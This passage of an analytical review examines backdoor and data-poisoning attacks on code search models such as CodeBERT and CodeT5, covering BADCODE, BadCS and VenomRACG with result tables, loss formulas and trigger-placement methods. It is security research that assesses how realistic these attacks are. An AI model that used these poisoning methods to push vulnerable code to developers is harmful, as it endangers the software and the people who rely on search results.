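| Target word | Model | Clean | Logging code, fixed | Logging code, grammar | BADCODE, fixed | BADCODE, mixed |
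|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| file | CodeBERT | 46.91% | 34.20% | 40.86% | 10.42% | 17.40% |
| file | CodeT5 | 45.28% | 23.49% | 26.80% | 10.17% | 22.32% |
| data | CodeBERT | 48.55% | 27.71% | 32.21% | 16.38% | 27.54% |
| data | CodeT5 | 46.73% | 31.02% | 33.60% | 8.28% | 26.67% |
| return | CodeBERT | 48.52% | 26.13% | 27.54% | 13.16% | 23.29% |
| return | CodeT5 | 48.15% | 23.77% | 27.53% | 8.38% | 22.19% |
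| Average | | 47.36% | 27.72% | 31.42% | 11.13% | 23.24% |

BADCODE with a fixed trigger has the lowest ANR in every row. Both triggers reduce ordinary search performance by about 1% at most. The average MRR is 0.9277 for the clean models, 0.9233 with the fixed trigger and 0.9178 with the mixed one.

Sun and colleagues say that BADCODE outperforms the earlier attack by 60%. This figure is the relative fall in ANR from the fixed logging code to BADCODE's fixed trigger, (27.72 − 11.13) / 27.72 = 59.8%. It doesn't mean that 60% more snippets reached the top. Compared with the clean models' average, the logging code raised the snippets by 19.6 percentage points and BADCODE raised them by 36.2, about 1.8 times as far.

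The attacks were less successful at getting planted snippets into the first five results. BADCODE's fixed trigger put 1.58% of them there on average, and the highest figure was 5.80%, for "return" on CodeT5. The fixed logging code put 0.03% there, and the mixed trigger put none. In a list of 1,000 snippets, an ANR of 11.13% is an average rank of 111, which is well up from 474 but still far down the list for someone looking for code to copy.

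### The best token and the average one

Sun and colleagues also tested five tokens for each target word on CodeBERT. The ANR ranges from 10.42% for `wb` to 26.98% for `xt`, both with "file", and averages 17.94% over all 15 tokens. For CodeBERT, the main table lists only the results of the best token for each word: `wb` for "file", `rec` for "data" and `exc` for "return". The average ANR of these three is 13.32%.

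This exaggerates BADCODE's advantage over the logging code, which has an average ANR of 29.35% on CodeBERT. The best tokens cut that by 55%, and an average token cuts it by 39%. BADCODE is still clearly better, and the researchers rightly note that an attacker could try several tokens and keep the best. But an outsider who doesn't know the victim's model would have to run these trials on a different model and hope that the same token works best on both.

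Part of a token's effect on rank exists before poisoning. On a clean CodeBERT, adding `wb` to a snippet brings its rank to 41.77%, whereas adding `num` leaves it at 54.14%. After poisoning, `num` reaches 17.67% with "data", an improvement of 36 points compared with 31 for `wb`, although `wb` still has the better final rank. Attackers might exploit such sensitivities directly, without poisoning the model. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) looks for these "natural backdoors" in code models and uses ANR to measure them in code search.

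### Less poison and rarer words

An attacker is unlikely to poison every training pair that contains a common word. The next table shows the ANR on CodeBERT when only some of these pairs contain the trigger, first for the fixed logging code and then for BADCODE's fixed trigger.

| Share of the target word's pairs | "file" | "data" | "return" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45.16% / 31.61% | 46.54% / 36.50% | 47.99% / 36.12% |
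| 50% | 39.33% / 21.86% | 38.54% / 26.18% | 40.51% / 27.69% |
| 75% | 37.61% / 16.66% | 32.38% / 19.59% | 31.69% / 20.91% |
| 100% | 34.20% / 10.42% | 27.71% / 16.38% | 26.13% / 15.60% |

For "return", the token here is `err`, not `exc`. At every share of poisoned pairs, BADCODE moves the snippets further than the logging code does. For "file", putting BADCODE's trigger in a quarter of the pairs, or 1.6% of the whole training set, moves the snippets further than putting the logging code in all of them. Sun and colleagues report much the same for the other two words, but "data" requires half the pairs and "return" three quarters. No planted snippet reached the top five results when half the pairs or fewer carried the trigger.

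The mixed trigger also looks better in light of these figures. Each of its five tokens appears in only about 20% of the target word's pairs, yet the mixed trigger's ANR for "file" on CodeBERT is 17.40%, far better than the 31.61% that a single token achieves in 25% of them. The same is true for "data" and "return". This is probably because, with a mixed trigger, every "file" description has a correct answer containing one of the five tokens. With a single token in a quarter of the pairs, three in four correct answers have no trigger, which works against the attack.

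Rare target words are harder to attack because the attacker has few pairs to poison. Chen and colleagues found that the attack almost never works for words that appear in fewer than 3% of the descriptions. "URI", the target word in the OAuthLib example, appears in only 0.22% of them. The attack may have worked in that example because the vulnerable function started so near the top of the ranking.

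To remedy this, they create more pairs from real ones that contain the rare word. They reword the descriptions, for instance by swapping in synonyms or translating them into another language and back. They also rewrite the functions by renaming variables, turning `a < b` into `b > a`, or replacing one kind of loop with another. They then insert the trigger into the enlarged set. Across four rare target words, this lowered the average ANR from 46.19% to 12.92% and raised the share of planted snippets in the first five results by 2.36 percentage points.

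Chen and colleagues call a target word low-frequency if it appears in less than 5% of training pairs. "URI" appears in about 900 of the 412,178 Python pairs, so an attacker would have to add about 20,700 pairs, or 23 new versions of each original, to reach that level. They argue that natural-looking variations will be difficult to spot. But a dataset builder who removes near-duplicates, as Husain and colleagues did for CodeSearchNet, might discard many of them without suspecting an attack.

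### Java and other kinds of model

The logging trigger only works in Python, because Java doesn't allow an import statement inside a function. A suffix on an identifier works in both. Sun and colleagues report an ANR of 23.21% for Java, which is almost identical to the 23.24% of the mixed trigger in Python but about twice the 11.13% of the fixed one. They call the Java and Python results similar, but don't say which trigger version, target word or model the Java figure is for. The figure therefore shows that the attack works in Java, but not how much less effective it is there than in Python.

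They also attacked a search model based on a graph neural network, which works on the structure of a program, such as its syntax tree and the flow of data between variables. The ANR fell from 48.91% to 14.69%, even though renaming a variable doesn't alter that structure. Presumably the graph's nodes still carry the names, and the model uses them.

Chen and colleagues extended the tests to five models: a recurrent network, a Transformer, a graph-based model, CodeBERT and CodeT5. The average ANR was 8.62%, somewhat better for the attacker than the 11.13% on the two pre-trained models alone. In their abstract, they claim a rise to the "top 6%", a stronger result than the average supports.

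BADCODE's main results date from 2023 and come from CodeBERT and CodeT5. They show that one token in a name can act as a trigger in models of that generation, but not how strongly a current model would respond.

### Later attacks that rename identifiers

Researchers now treat names and inserted statements as the two standard places for a trigger in code. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) focuses on triggers in names as the more serious threat. In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025), Ye, Li and colleagues divide name-based attacks into those that extend an existing name, as BADCODE does, and those that replace the whole name.

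Replacing the whole name gives the strongest results for code search. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) attack a CodeBERT model that fetches code for a generator. Their method, VenomRACG, uses a different token from BADCODE and puts it in a different place.

BADCODE chooses tokens that fit the target word, while Li and colleagues choose ones that are rare in ordinary code but common in code with known vulnerabilities, so that the trigger won't look out of place in a vulnerable snippet. This produces odd-looking tokens such as `obos` for "file" and `smugg` for "given".

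To place the token in a training function, they try replacing each variable in turn and measure how far the function's embedding moves:

δᵢ = 1 − cos(embedding of the original function, embedding with variable i replaced)

They keep the replacement with the largest δ. If replacing `path` gives a δ of 0.08 and replacing `i` gives 0.01, the trigger replaces `path`. This removes a good clue to what the function does, so the model has to rely more on the trigger to match the function with its description. Qi and colleagues' mismatched pairs also left the model with little else to learn from, and had a similarly strong effect. BADCODE keeps every original name and only adds to one of them, so the model can still use the old clues.

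Li and colleagues tested the placement rule separately, with "file" as the target word. A planted snippet reached the first five results for 16.49% of the queries when the trigger replaced the variables that changed the embedding least, and for 50.04% when it replaced the variables that changed it most.

They also ran BADCODE under the same conditions, planting ten vulnerable snippets in an index of 22,176. The table shows how often at least one of the ten ranked in the top five results. When choosing the snippets, the attacker either knew the contents of the index or had to rely on other public code.

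| Target word | BADCODE, index known | VenomRACG, index known | BADCODE, index unknown | VenomRACG, index unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| given | 0.23% | 36.64% | 0.23% | 51.29% |
| file | 2.30% | 50.04% | 1.22% | 39.41% |
| get | 0.35% | 38.58% | 0.43% | 42.13% |

BADCODE's figures are as low as in the original experiments, even with ten chances per query. Knowing the index made no consistent difference, and VenomRACG did better without that knowledge for two of the three words.

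VenomRACG's percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Sun and colleagues, who tracked one snippet at a time from the middle of the list. A fairer figure comes from a test in which Li and colleagues planted a single snippet for "file". It reached the first five results for 12.22% of the queries, a higher rate than ten BADCODE snippets achieved. Li and colleagues used their shortest vulnerable snippet, which probably helped because the trigger makes up more of a short function. Careful selection explains only part of the success with ten snippets, since ten random ones still reached the first five for 38.50% of the queries.

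The attacker in this scenario trains the search model and publishes it for others to download, which gives them more control than someone who can only contribute training data. But the training uses an ordinary loss on altered query–code pairs, so an outsider could in principle prepare the same pairs with a public copy of CodeBERT. They would still have to get those pairs into the victim's training set in place of the clean originals.

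## What can an attacker do who supplies the model or its pre-trained encoder?

An attacker who supplies the search model controls its training, and can rank planted snippets much higher than an attacker who only contributes data. In the main experiments of Qi and colleagues, a backdoored model put the planted snippet in the first five results for 81% to 100% of targeted queries. Developers do use models made by strangers, and Li and colleagues note that they often build on pre-trained models from public hubs such as Hugging Face. Some download a finished search model, and others download a general code encoder and fine-tune it (train it further) on their own data.

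*Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a literature review, distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker controls only the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker can also manipulate the training process. Who trains the model last also matters for code search, because a developer who fine-tunes a poisoned encoder may overwrite its backdoor.

| | Attacker contributes data | Attacker publishes a search model | Attacker publishes a general encoder |
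|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the training loss? | The victim | The attacker | The attacker for pre-training, the victim for fine-tuning |
| Who chooses the query–code pairs for search? | The victim, from data that includes the attacker's | The attacker | The victim |
| Who trains the model last? | The victim | The attacker | The victim |
| Must the index contain a planted snippet? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

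An attacker who publishes a model doesn't have to get thousands of functions past the filters of a dataset like CodeSearchNet. The poisoned training pairs can be near-duplicates or make no sense, because the victim never has to see them. But the attacker still has to get vulnerable code into the index that the victim searches. If a company downloaded a backdoored model but searched only code written by its own staff, the index would contain none of the attacker's code for the backdoor to rank highly.

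### How BadCS trains a backdoored model

BadCS, the attack by Qi and colleagues, combines the mismatched pairs described earlier with a loss that trains the model to imitate a clean one.

For Python, the researchers start from 251,820 pairs, a filtered version of the CodeSearchNet data. They draw 30% of them at random, sort the descriptions into three clusters by their wording, and keep a third of each cluster, about 25,200 pairs. For each description in this selection, a clean CodeBERT then finds the least similar function in the same selection. This takes about 630 million comparisons, instead of the 63 billion needed to search the whole dataset.

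In the main experiments, the attacker adds the target word `pyx2obj` to these descriptions for Python and `voters` for Java, each found in about 0.1% of descriptions. The triggers are fixed logging code, logging code with varying text, and a new function name, `function_1`. The fixed Python logging code loops over `range(0, 10)`, so it runs, unlike Wan and colleagues' empty loop, although Qi and colleagues call the logging code dead. The attacker adds the poisoned pairs to the original data without replacing any of it.

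Next, the attacker trains a clean model on the original data and uses it as a teacher. Through knowledge distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, the infected model learns to give the same similarity scores as the teacher, except where the attacker wants a different result.

Let C be the candidate snippets for a query q, f(q, C) the teacher's list of scores for them, and f′(q, C) the infected model's list. For the ordinary queries, Q_b, the loss is

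L₁ = Σ_{q ∈ Q_b} MSE( f(q, C), f′(q, C) )

where MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between the two lists. For the poisoned queries, Q_p, the attacker first changes the teacher's scores:

L₂ = Σ_{q ∈ Q_p} MSE( r(f(q, C), z), f′(q, C) )

Here z is the set of candidates that contain the trigger. The function r changes only their scores. If y is the teacher's list and yₛ its score for snippet s, then

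r(y, z)ₛ = α · max(y) if s is in z, and yₛ otherwise.

Every triggered snippet gets the teacher's highest score multiplied by α, which Qi and colleagues set to 1.5. The total loss is (L₁ + L₂)/N, where N is the number of samples.

In the earlier batch example, the similarities were 0.2 for the triggered function and 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two. If these are the teacher's scores for a poisoned query, the triggered function's new score is 1.5 times the highest, or 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the other two scores stay the same. An infected model that so far copies the teacher exactly then has only one error to correct, the gap between 0.2 and 0.9. The softmax loss in the earlier example also pushed the other two functions down, even though one of them might have been a good answer.

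Qi and colleagues designed the loss this way to protect ordinary search. Adding a trigger to a function doesn't change what it does, yet the usual loss treats the triggered version as a wrong answer to the original description. The teacher, which was trained without the backdoor, normally gives both versions similar scores, and L₁ trains the infected model to do the same. This should also keep triggered snippets from falling in the rankings for queries without the target word, as they did in Wan and colleagues' experiments, but Qi and colleagues don't report those ranks.

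### What the success rates measure

For each test query, the researchers take the snippet that originally ranked 500th, add the trigger, and check whether it reaches the top five. The table compares BadCS with plain data poisoning, which uses random pairs and the ordinary loss. GraphCodeBERT is a pre-trained model similar to CodeBERT that also uses the flow of data between variables. Each range covers the results for the three triggers.

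| Model | Python, plain poisoning | Python, BadCS | Java, plain poisoning | Java, BadCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN | 0.04–2.52% | 99.55–99.71% | 0.16–5.27% | 98.49–98.82% |
| Transformer | 0.02–0.27% | 100% | 0.10–0.38% | 99.75–100% |
| CodeBERT | 0.72–5.14% | 97.55–98.15% | 0.58–4.54% | 93.58–95.66% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 4.85–9.22% | 91.46–92.25% | 4.30–7.12% | 80.93–83.10% |

These percentages are ASR@5, which Wan and colleagues and Sun and colleagues also used. Taken literally, Qi and colleagues' formula counts only ranks less than 5, so it would be slightly stricter. The starting position is also similar. On the Python Transformer, every planted snippet reached the top five and the ANR was 0.10%. If nearly all of them ranked first, the list had about 1,000 candidates, so rank 500 was the middle.

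The measure therefore allows a fair comparison with BADCODE's 1.58%, but the two attackers have very different powers. The target words also differ, although this seems to matter little. When Qi and colleagues tried ten target words, including "file" and "path", with the fixed trigger, BadCS succeeded for at least 98% of queries on BiRNN and the Transformer. Chen, Sun and colleagues had poisoned only descriptions that already contained the target word, so they found words in fewer than 3% of descriptions very hard to attack. An attacker who can add the word to any description doesn't have that problem.

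These figures are not directly comparable with VenomRACG's, where success means that at least one of ten planted snippets reaches the top five in an index of 22,176. A larger index contains more code that could outrank a planted snippet. On Java, GraphCodeBERT's ANR with the renamed function was 0.47%, an average rank of about 5 among 1,000 candidates. In the larger index, the same ANR would mean an average rank of 104.

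Search quality rose slightly in most cases. The BadCS models had a higher MRR than the clean models, by an average of 0.0049 on Python and 0.0046 on Java. Only the Transformer's MRR on Java fell, from 0.6594 to between 0.6564 and 0.6582. Qi and colleagues consider search quality important because developers won't adopt a model that performs worse.

The increase probably comes from the distillation, not the backdoor. Comparing BadCS with a clean model trained to copy the same teacher would test this, but the researchers compare it only with clean models trained the ordinary way. The reason doesn't matter to a developer choosing a model, because the infected one would have the better score.

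### Which part requires control of training

An attacker who only contributes data cannot use the BadCS loss. Computing it requires a clean teacher model, a list of the poisoned queries, and a record of which snippets contain the trigger. The victim's training program has none of these and applies its own loss to every pair. The results of 81% to 100% therefore apply to an attacker who trains the model and gives it to the victim.

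Qi and colleagues also tested the two parts of BadCS separately on BiRNN and the Transformer using the fixed trigger. The table shows the ASR@5.

| Method | BiRNN, Python | Transformer, Python | BiRNN, Java | Transformer, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain poisoning | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.16% | 0.10% |
| Mismatched pairs, ordinary loss | 92.90% | 99.96% | 94.89% | 97.86% |
| Random pairs, BadCS loss | 100% | 100% | 99.98% | 100% |
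| Both | 99.71% | 100% | 98.68% | 100% |

Either part is enough for these two models. The loss works without carefully chosen pairs because it directly sets a high score for every triggered snippet. Choosing the pairs carefully helps when few are poisoned. With 1% of the Java samples poisoned, the attack succeeded for 98.08% of queries when the pairs were mismatched and 85.87% when they were random. But an attacker who trains the model can poison as many pairs as they like, so needing fewer mainly saves computation.

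The mismatched pairs are more worrying when used by an attacker who doesn't control training, because they work with an ordinary loss. Such an attacker could select them with a public copy of CodeBERT, but would still have to get them past the victim's filters. Qi and colleagues didn't test the pairs with an ordinary loss on CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT, so the high success rates on those models might depend on the custom loss.

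### A published model trained with an ordinary loss

VenomRACG, the attack by Li and colleagues described earlier, also relies on a published model but needs no special loss. The attacker trains the model for up to six passes over the training data and keeps the version that searches best on the validation data. The attacker then uploads it to a hub, perhaps as an improved version of CodeBERT, and publishes a few vulnerable snippets where the victim developer is likely to collect code. The developer downloads the model and uses it as it is.

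At least one of the ten planted snippets ranked first for 10.81% to 17.64% of queries and in the top ten for 51.18% to 66.06%. These ranges cover all three target words, and attackers both with and without knowledge of the index's contents. In their introduction, Li and colleagues attribute their headline ASR@5 of 51.29% to an attacker who knows the index, but in their results they report it for one who doesn't.

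These models also scored higher than the clean one on queries without a target word, with an MRR between 0.657 and 0.669 compared with 0.614. Li and colleagues suggest that the trigger helps the model separate targeted from ordinary queries. But the clean model may have come from a poor training run, since five of the six models they poisoned with the two older attacks also beat it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor improves search, though it shows no sign of harm.

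Li and colleagues give the attacker more power than VenomRACG uses. Combining VenomRACG's triggers with the BadCS loss might rank the planted snippets even higher, though neither group tried this. If a developer uses the downloaded model unchanged, the attacker has done all the training and can measure how well the backdoor works before publishing the model.

### How a backdoor can survive clean fine-tuning

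An attacker who publishes a general encoder has no such certainty, because the victim fine-tunes it afterwards. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!* (2026), a paper from the software engineering conference ICSE, describes an attack in which the attacker releases a poisoned encoder, a developer fine-tunes it on clean data, and the resulting model inherits the backdoor. Checking the developer's dataset would not reveal the attack, because the dataset contains no poison.

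According to the abstract, the attack succeeded 91.62% of the time on average across three pre-trained models and three software engineering tasks, and reduced the models' performance by 1.26%. The abstract doesn't explain how the backdoor survives. It also doesn't name the tasks, so the average can't be taken as a result for code search.

*Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to make a backdoor survive. The attack poisons the pre-training of PLBART and CodeT5, two models that can analyse and write code. In each model, an encoder reads the input and a decoder produces the output. For tasks that classify code, such as detecting defects, the attack uses the decoder's output vector for the end-of-sequence token, because this vector carries information about the whole input. Training makes the vector nearly the same for every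 input with a certain trigger, whatever else the input contains.

These vectors consist of blocks, each filled with either −1s or 1s. With six numbers in three blocks, one vector would be (−1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1), and there would be 2³ = 8 possible vectors, each available for a different trigger. For clean inputs, a second loss keeps the model's output close to that of a frozen clean copy. BadCS protects ordinary behaviour in much the same way, but it copies similarity scores between queries and code, while this attack copies the vector for a single input.

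If a developer then fine-tunes the model to label functions as defective or sound, the model learns which regions of the vector space belong to each label. Functions with the same trigger still map to nearly the same point, so they all get the same label. The attacker doesn't need to know the labels during pre-training, because different triggers map to different points and the attacker can later pick a trigger that gives the desired label.

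This works only if fine-tuning leaves the triggered vectors roughly unchanged. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore choose triggers that should rarely occur in the developer's data. In text, they use the fragments "cl" and "tp", which are extremely rare in a large collection of books. In code, they use statements such as a condition that a sine is less than −1, which is never true. If no fine-tuning example contains the trigger, no example directly teaches the model to respond to it differently. The model's other weights still change, so the triggered vectors are likely, but not guaranteed, to stay roughly the same.

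### Why code search may be harder to attack this way

Li, Liu and colleagues tested their attack on defect detection, clone detection, translation between programming languages, code repair, and code generation from text. None of these is code search, and success on them doesn't guarantee success on code search.

In a classification task, the attacker submits an input containing the trigger and needs the encoder to map it to the target class's region. In code search, the attacker controls the planted snippet but not the query. The snippet's vector has to be closer to the query's vector than the vectors of the other snippets in the index are, so the attack depends on how the model encodes both the query and the snippet.

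The requirement that triggers be rare is also a problem. A rare pattern in the planted snippet could survive fine-tuning for the reason just given. But the target word has to be common, or hardly anyone will type it, so it will also be common in the fine-tuning data. Each pass over CodeSearchNet's Python data would include about 25,800 clean descriptions containing "file", each paired with a function that lacks the trigger. Training would pull these descriptions towards their own functions.

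Suppose the poisoned encoder initially places "file" queries 10 degrees from triggered snippets, a cosine similarity of 0.98. Fine-tuning might leave the snippets' vectors in place but turn a query's vector towards its correct function, leaving it 60 degrees from the triggered snippets (a similarity of 0.50) and 20 degrees from the correct function (0.94). The trigger would still produce the attacker's vector, but the planted snippet would no longer rank first.

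These numbers are invented. An attacker might also get around the problem, for example by training the encoder to withstand simulated fine-tuning. Alternatively, the attacker could drop the target word and try to place code containing the trigger near the middle of all query vectors. That might raise a snippet's rank slightly in many searches, but it would also make the snippet appear in searches it doesn't fit.

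Attacks of this type may not survive fine-tuning. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026), which studies image models, reports that earlier attacks often fail when the victim fine-tunes the whole model, because they assume that some layers stay frozen or that the new data resembles the old. Both problems can arise in code search. For instance, Li and colleagues fine-tune CodeBERT for search, and the model has to learn a new objective, matching descriptions with code.

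Full fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, however. Jin and colleagues optimise the trigger, poison the encoder, and then train the encoder to conceal the backdoor, which clean fine-tuning later reactivates. Their attack succeeded up to 97% of the time in tests on six datasets and three model architectures, even when the whole model was fine-tuned on a different kind of data. Testing a downloaded encoder before fine-tuning could therefore miss such a backdoor.

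A direct test for code search would fine-tune a clean and a poisoned encoder on the same clean query–code pairs, then compare how highly each ranks the planted snippet. The test would have to use ordinary target words and vary the amount of fine-tuning, because a backdoor that survives fine-tuning on a few thousand pairs might not survive 412,178.

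## How likely is it that a developer sees the planted snippet?

An attacker who can only contribute training data will rarely get an arbitrary snippet onto the first page of results. In Sun and colleagues' main experiments, BADCODE put an average of 1.58% of planted snippets in the first five results, although the snippets' average position was in the top 11%. A snippet that already nearly answers the query has a much better chance. About 40% of those that started at rank 11 reached the first five.

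### What "top 11%" means on a results page

An ANR of 11.13% corresponds to very different ranks depending on how many snippets the tool searches.

| Snippets in the list | Average rank |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 111 |
| 22,176 (the Python test set) | 2,468 |
| 1,000,000 | 111,300 |

The table is based on the assumption that a longer list contains the same mix of strong and weak competitors. None of these ranks would be visible in a tool that shows ten results, which Sun and colleagues describe as typical.

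Neither they nor Wan and colleagues state how long their lists were. The best guess is about 1,000, which Qi and colleagues' results imply. If planted snippets were spread evenly over the first 222 of 1,000 places, their ANR would be about 11%, and 2.3% of them (5/222) would be in the first five. The measured 1.58% is close to that. With 22,176 candidates, an even spread over the same fraction of the list would put only 0.1% in the first five.

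The clean CodeBERT in Sun and colleagues' tests has an MRR of 0.92, while the one that Li and colleagues used to search all 22,176 test functions has an MRR of 0.614. This gap is also some evidence that Sun and colleagues searched a short list, because the right function is easier to find among fewer candidates.

Another possible reason for the gap is that the better CodeBERT was a cross-encoder, which reads the query and the snippet together. Neither Wan and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues say whether theirs was. When Wan and colleagues tested a defence, though, they took the code embeddings from BiRNN and the Transformer but the last hidden state from CodeBERT, which may suggest that their CodeBERT had no separate code embedding. Li and colleagues specify that their CodeBERT encodes query and code separately.

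Search tools normally use a cross-encoder only to rerank the top results of an earlier retrieval step, so it would never score a planted snippet ranked in the middle of a large index.

Li and colleagues report that 6.28% of queries contain "file", or about 1,390 of the 22,176 in the test set. BADCODE's success rate of 1.08% for "file" on CodeBERT is therefore about 15 queries, and its 0.07% on CodeT5 is about one.

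Li and colleagues also provide the most realistic test of the older attacks, in which they planted ten vulnerable snippets among the whole test set. The table compares the results for an attacker who knows the index with what ten snippets would achieve if they were ranked at random.

| Target word | Logging code, top 5 | Logging code, top 10 | BADCODE, top 5 | BADCODE, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
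| given | 3.54% | 8.36% | 0.23% | 0.41% |
| file | 1.74% | 3.98% | 2.30% | 4.02% |
| get | 0.69% | 1.47% | 0.35% | 0.87% |
| Ten snippets at random | 0.23% | 0.45% | 0.23% | 0.45% |

For "given", BADCODE did no better than chance. For "file", it did about ten times better than chance, but still put a planted snippet in the first five results in only one search in 43. The logging code did better than BADCODE for two of the three words, which reverses the order Sun and colleagues found on pre-trained models. Random placement is only a rough baseline, since real snippets fit some queries better than others. A clean model searching an index with the same ten snippets would be a better control, but Li and colleagues report no success rate for one.

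### When the snippet already fits the query

Sun and colleagues argue that starting in the middle of the list is unrealistic, because an attacker could add the trigger to a snippet just below the visible results. They therefore repeated the test with whichever snippet ranked 11th. Chen and colleagues report the same figures and specify that the model was CodeBERT and that BADCODE used its fixed trigger.

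| Final rank | Logging code | BADCODE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 20.75% | 40.06% |
| 6 to 10 | 44.15% | 38.69% |
| 11 or lower | 35.10% | 21.25% |

BADCODE's ASR@10 is 78.75%, compared with 64.90% for the logging code. The difference in ASR@5 is more informative, because the small shifts in rank that a trigger causes on a clean model could lift some snippets into the top ten. If those shifts went up as often as down, an ASR@10 approaching 50% would be little evidence that the poisoning worked. Sun and colleagues don't report how a clean model ranks the same altered snippets.

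An invented example shows why the same backdoor can work much better on a snippet that starts at rank 11 than on one that starts at rank 500. Suppose that, for one query, the fifth result has a similarity of 0.58, the 11th 0.49, the 100th 0.30 and the 500th 0.10, and that the trigger adds 0.20 to any snippet. The snippet from rank 500 now scores 0.30 and moves to around rank 100, where a developer is still very unlikely to see it. The snippet from rank 11 needed only 0.09 more to match the fifth result, so its new score of 0.69 puts it in the top five.

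Relevance also matters after the search, because a developer will skip code that doesn't do what they need. The attacker can add a flaw to a good answer, so a test that starts with a snippet from the middle of the list is a poor model of a careful attack. It measures how much the trigger can raise the rank of a snippet that is otherwise not very relevant.

The rank-11 test used a different snippet for each query, chosen because it was already 11th, so the figures don't mean that one planted snippet would reach the first ten in 78.75% of searches for the target word. A flawed function for deleting files might start near the top for "remove a temporary file" but would start much lower for "read the header of an audio file". An attacker would need to plant many snippets to start high across hundreds of different "file" queries. A single snippet could still be dangerous if it answered a very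 common request.

An attacker who needs to raise the snippet only a few places in the ranking may not need to poison training data to plant a backdoor. Giving the function a name closer to the wording of the query could be enough.

### How many poisoned pairs the attack needs

Wan and colleagues write in their abstract that the attack works by adding "a few specially-crafted source code files" to the training data. Their experiments used between 10,000 and 26,000 poisoned pairs. Both statements can be true, because one file can contain many functions, but "a few" understates the effort. Sun and colleagues similarly assume that the attacker has access to "a small set of training data", then poison up to 11.9% of it.

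Chen and colleagues report 412,178 Python pairs, including 20,856 for "data", 25,761 for "file" and 49,007 for "return". The next table combines these counts with BADCODE's ASR@5 on CodeBERT when only some of the target word's pairs are poisoned.

| Target word | Half the pairs | Three quarters | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| data | 10,400 pairs, 0% | 15,600 pairs, 0.22% | 20,856 pairs, 0.73% |
| file | 12,900 pairs, 0% | 19,300 pairs, 0.22% | 25,761 pairs, 1.08% |
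| return | 24,500 pairs, 0% | 36,800 pairs, 0.14% | 49,007 pairs, 1.96% |

Even these counts are too low for an outsider, who can add poisoned pairs but can't replace the clean ones. If all 25,761 clean "file" pairs stay in the training set, the attacker must add another 25,761 to control half of the "file" pairs, and 77,283 to control three quarters. The share could never reach 100%, where the attack works best. The added pairs would also enlarge the training set, so the results might differ somewhat from those in the table.

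Wan and colleagues consider such poisoning easy because public repositories are open to anyone, and Chen and colleagues call the attack feasible in practice. But neither group tested whether a dataset builder would collect the poisoned code, and attackers still can't access companies' private code.

Both groups also cite precedent for their poisoning rates. Wan and colleagues point to an attack on image recognition that poisoned 5% and 10% of the training data, and Chen and colleagues call 5% a common setting. Using the same rates makes experiments comparable, but it doesn't show that an outsider could supply 5% of the functions in someone else's training set.

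The experiments also bypassed CodeSearchNet's filters, which might discard a copy of an existing function with only one name changed. An attacker could avoid this by writing tens of thousands of new functions, many of them with a language model, but none of these experiments tried it.

Less poison might be enough for a snippet that already ranks 11th, since it needs only a small boost. Sun and colleagues varied the amount of poison only for snippets from the middle of the list, so the amount needed for this more promising attack is unknown.

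The much smaller figure in Li and colleagues' abstract, 0.05%, is the ratio of the ten planted snippets to the size of the index. Their attack also adds a trigger to every training pair that contains the target word, about 25,800 pairs for "file". Their attacker trains the model and can easily change that many pairs, but this would be hard for someone who contributes public code.

### Models newer than CodeBERT

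Published tests provide little evidence about the embedding models that a new search tool would use today. CodeBERT dates from 2020 and CodeT5 from 2021. The most recent of these attacks, which Li and colleagues presented in December 2025, still uses CodeBERT as the retriever, although the generators it feeds are much newer. Chen and colleagues cover large code language models separately from their main results, which come from LSTM (a recurrent network), a Transformer, CodeBERT, CodeT5 and a graph-based model.

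Those results depend heavily on the choice of model. The table gives the ASR@5 for snippets from the middle of the list, using the fixed trigger.

| Model | Clean MRR | "file" | "data" | "return" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.2026 | 72.73% | 65.98% | 74.02% |
| Transformer | 0.5831 | 6.03% | 4.15% | 5.26% |
| CodeBERT | 0.9201 | 1.08% | 0.73% | 0.88% |
| CodeT5 | 0.9353 | 0.07% | 0.89% | 5.80% |

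The attack reliably reaches the first page only on the LSTM, by far the worst search model. ASR@5 is about 71% on the LSTM and about 5% on the Transformer. The carefully chosen token has almost no advantage over the logging code, with an average ASR@5 across the two models of 38.03% for the token and 37.70% for the logging code.

Better search models are not necessarily safer, so current models can't be assumed to be safer than older ones. For "return", CodeT5 let through more than six times as many planted snippets as CodeBERT, even though it has the highest MRR in the table. Li and colleagues' results on CodeBERT also show that a model can resist one way of placing the trigger and be very vulnerable to another.

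The size of the training data could matter as much as the model's design. If a developer trained on 10 million pairs, 25,761 poisoned ones would make up 0.26% of the data instead of 6.2%. The larger set would probably also contain many more unpoisoned "file" functions without the trigger. But a company that fine-tunes a current model on a small public dataset could have a much higher share of poisoned pairs. Testing this would require poisoning a fixed number of pairs, training a current embedding model on them, and searching a full index.

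### Whether a developer would use it

None of the attack experiments gave programmers a ranked list and recorded which snippet they copied. A high ASR@k therefore doesn't show that anyone would choose the planted snippet over the results around it.

The closest evidence is Sun and colleagues' study of whether people can recognise the triggers. Six computer science undergraduates, in two groups of three, looked for 25 altered functions among 100. By majority vote, each group found at least 23 of the functions with logging code, but only 8 to 10 of those with a BADCODE trigger, which is a short suffix. They also wrongly flagged 8 to 13 clean functions in the BADCODE sets.

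The students had little time, however. The instructions, which Chen and colleagues reproduce, allowed one hour for three sets of 100 snippets, or 12 seconds per snippet. A programmer about to paste a function into a project may read it more carefully, or not at all.

The altered functions were also clean code with a trigger added but no bait. The study therefore measured how well a name like `expired_ite` blends in. It did not test whether a programmer would notice a shell command built from user input or a file that the code never closes.

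## What happens when a code generator retrieves vulnerable code?

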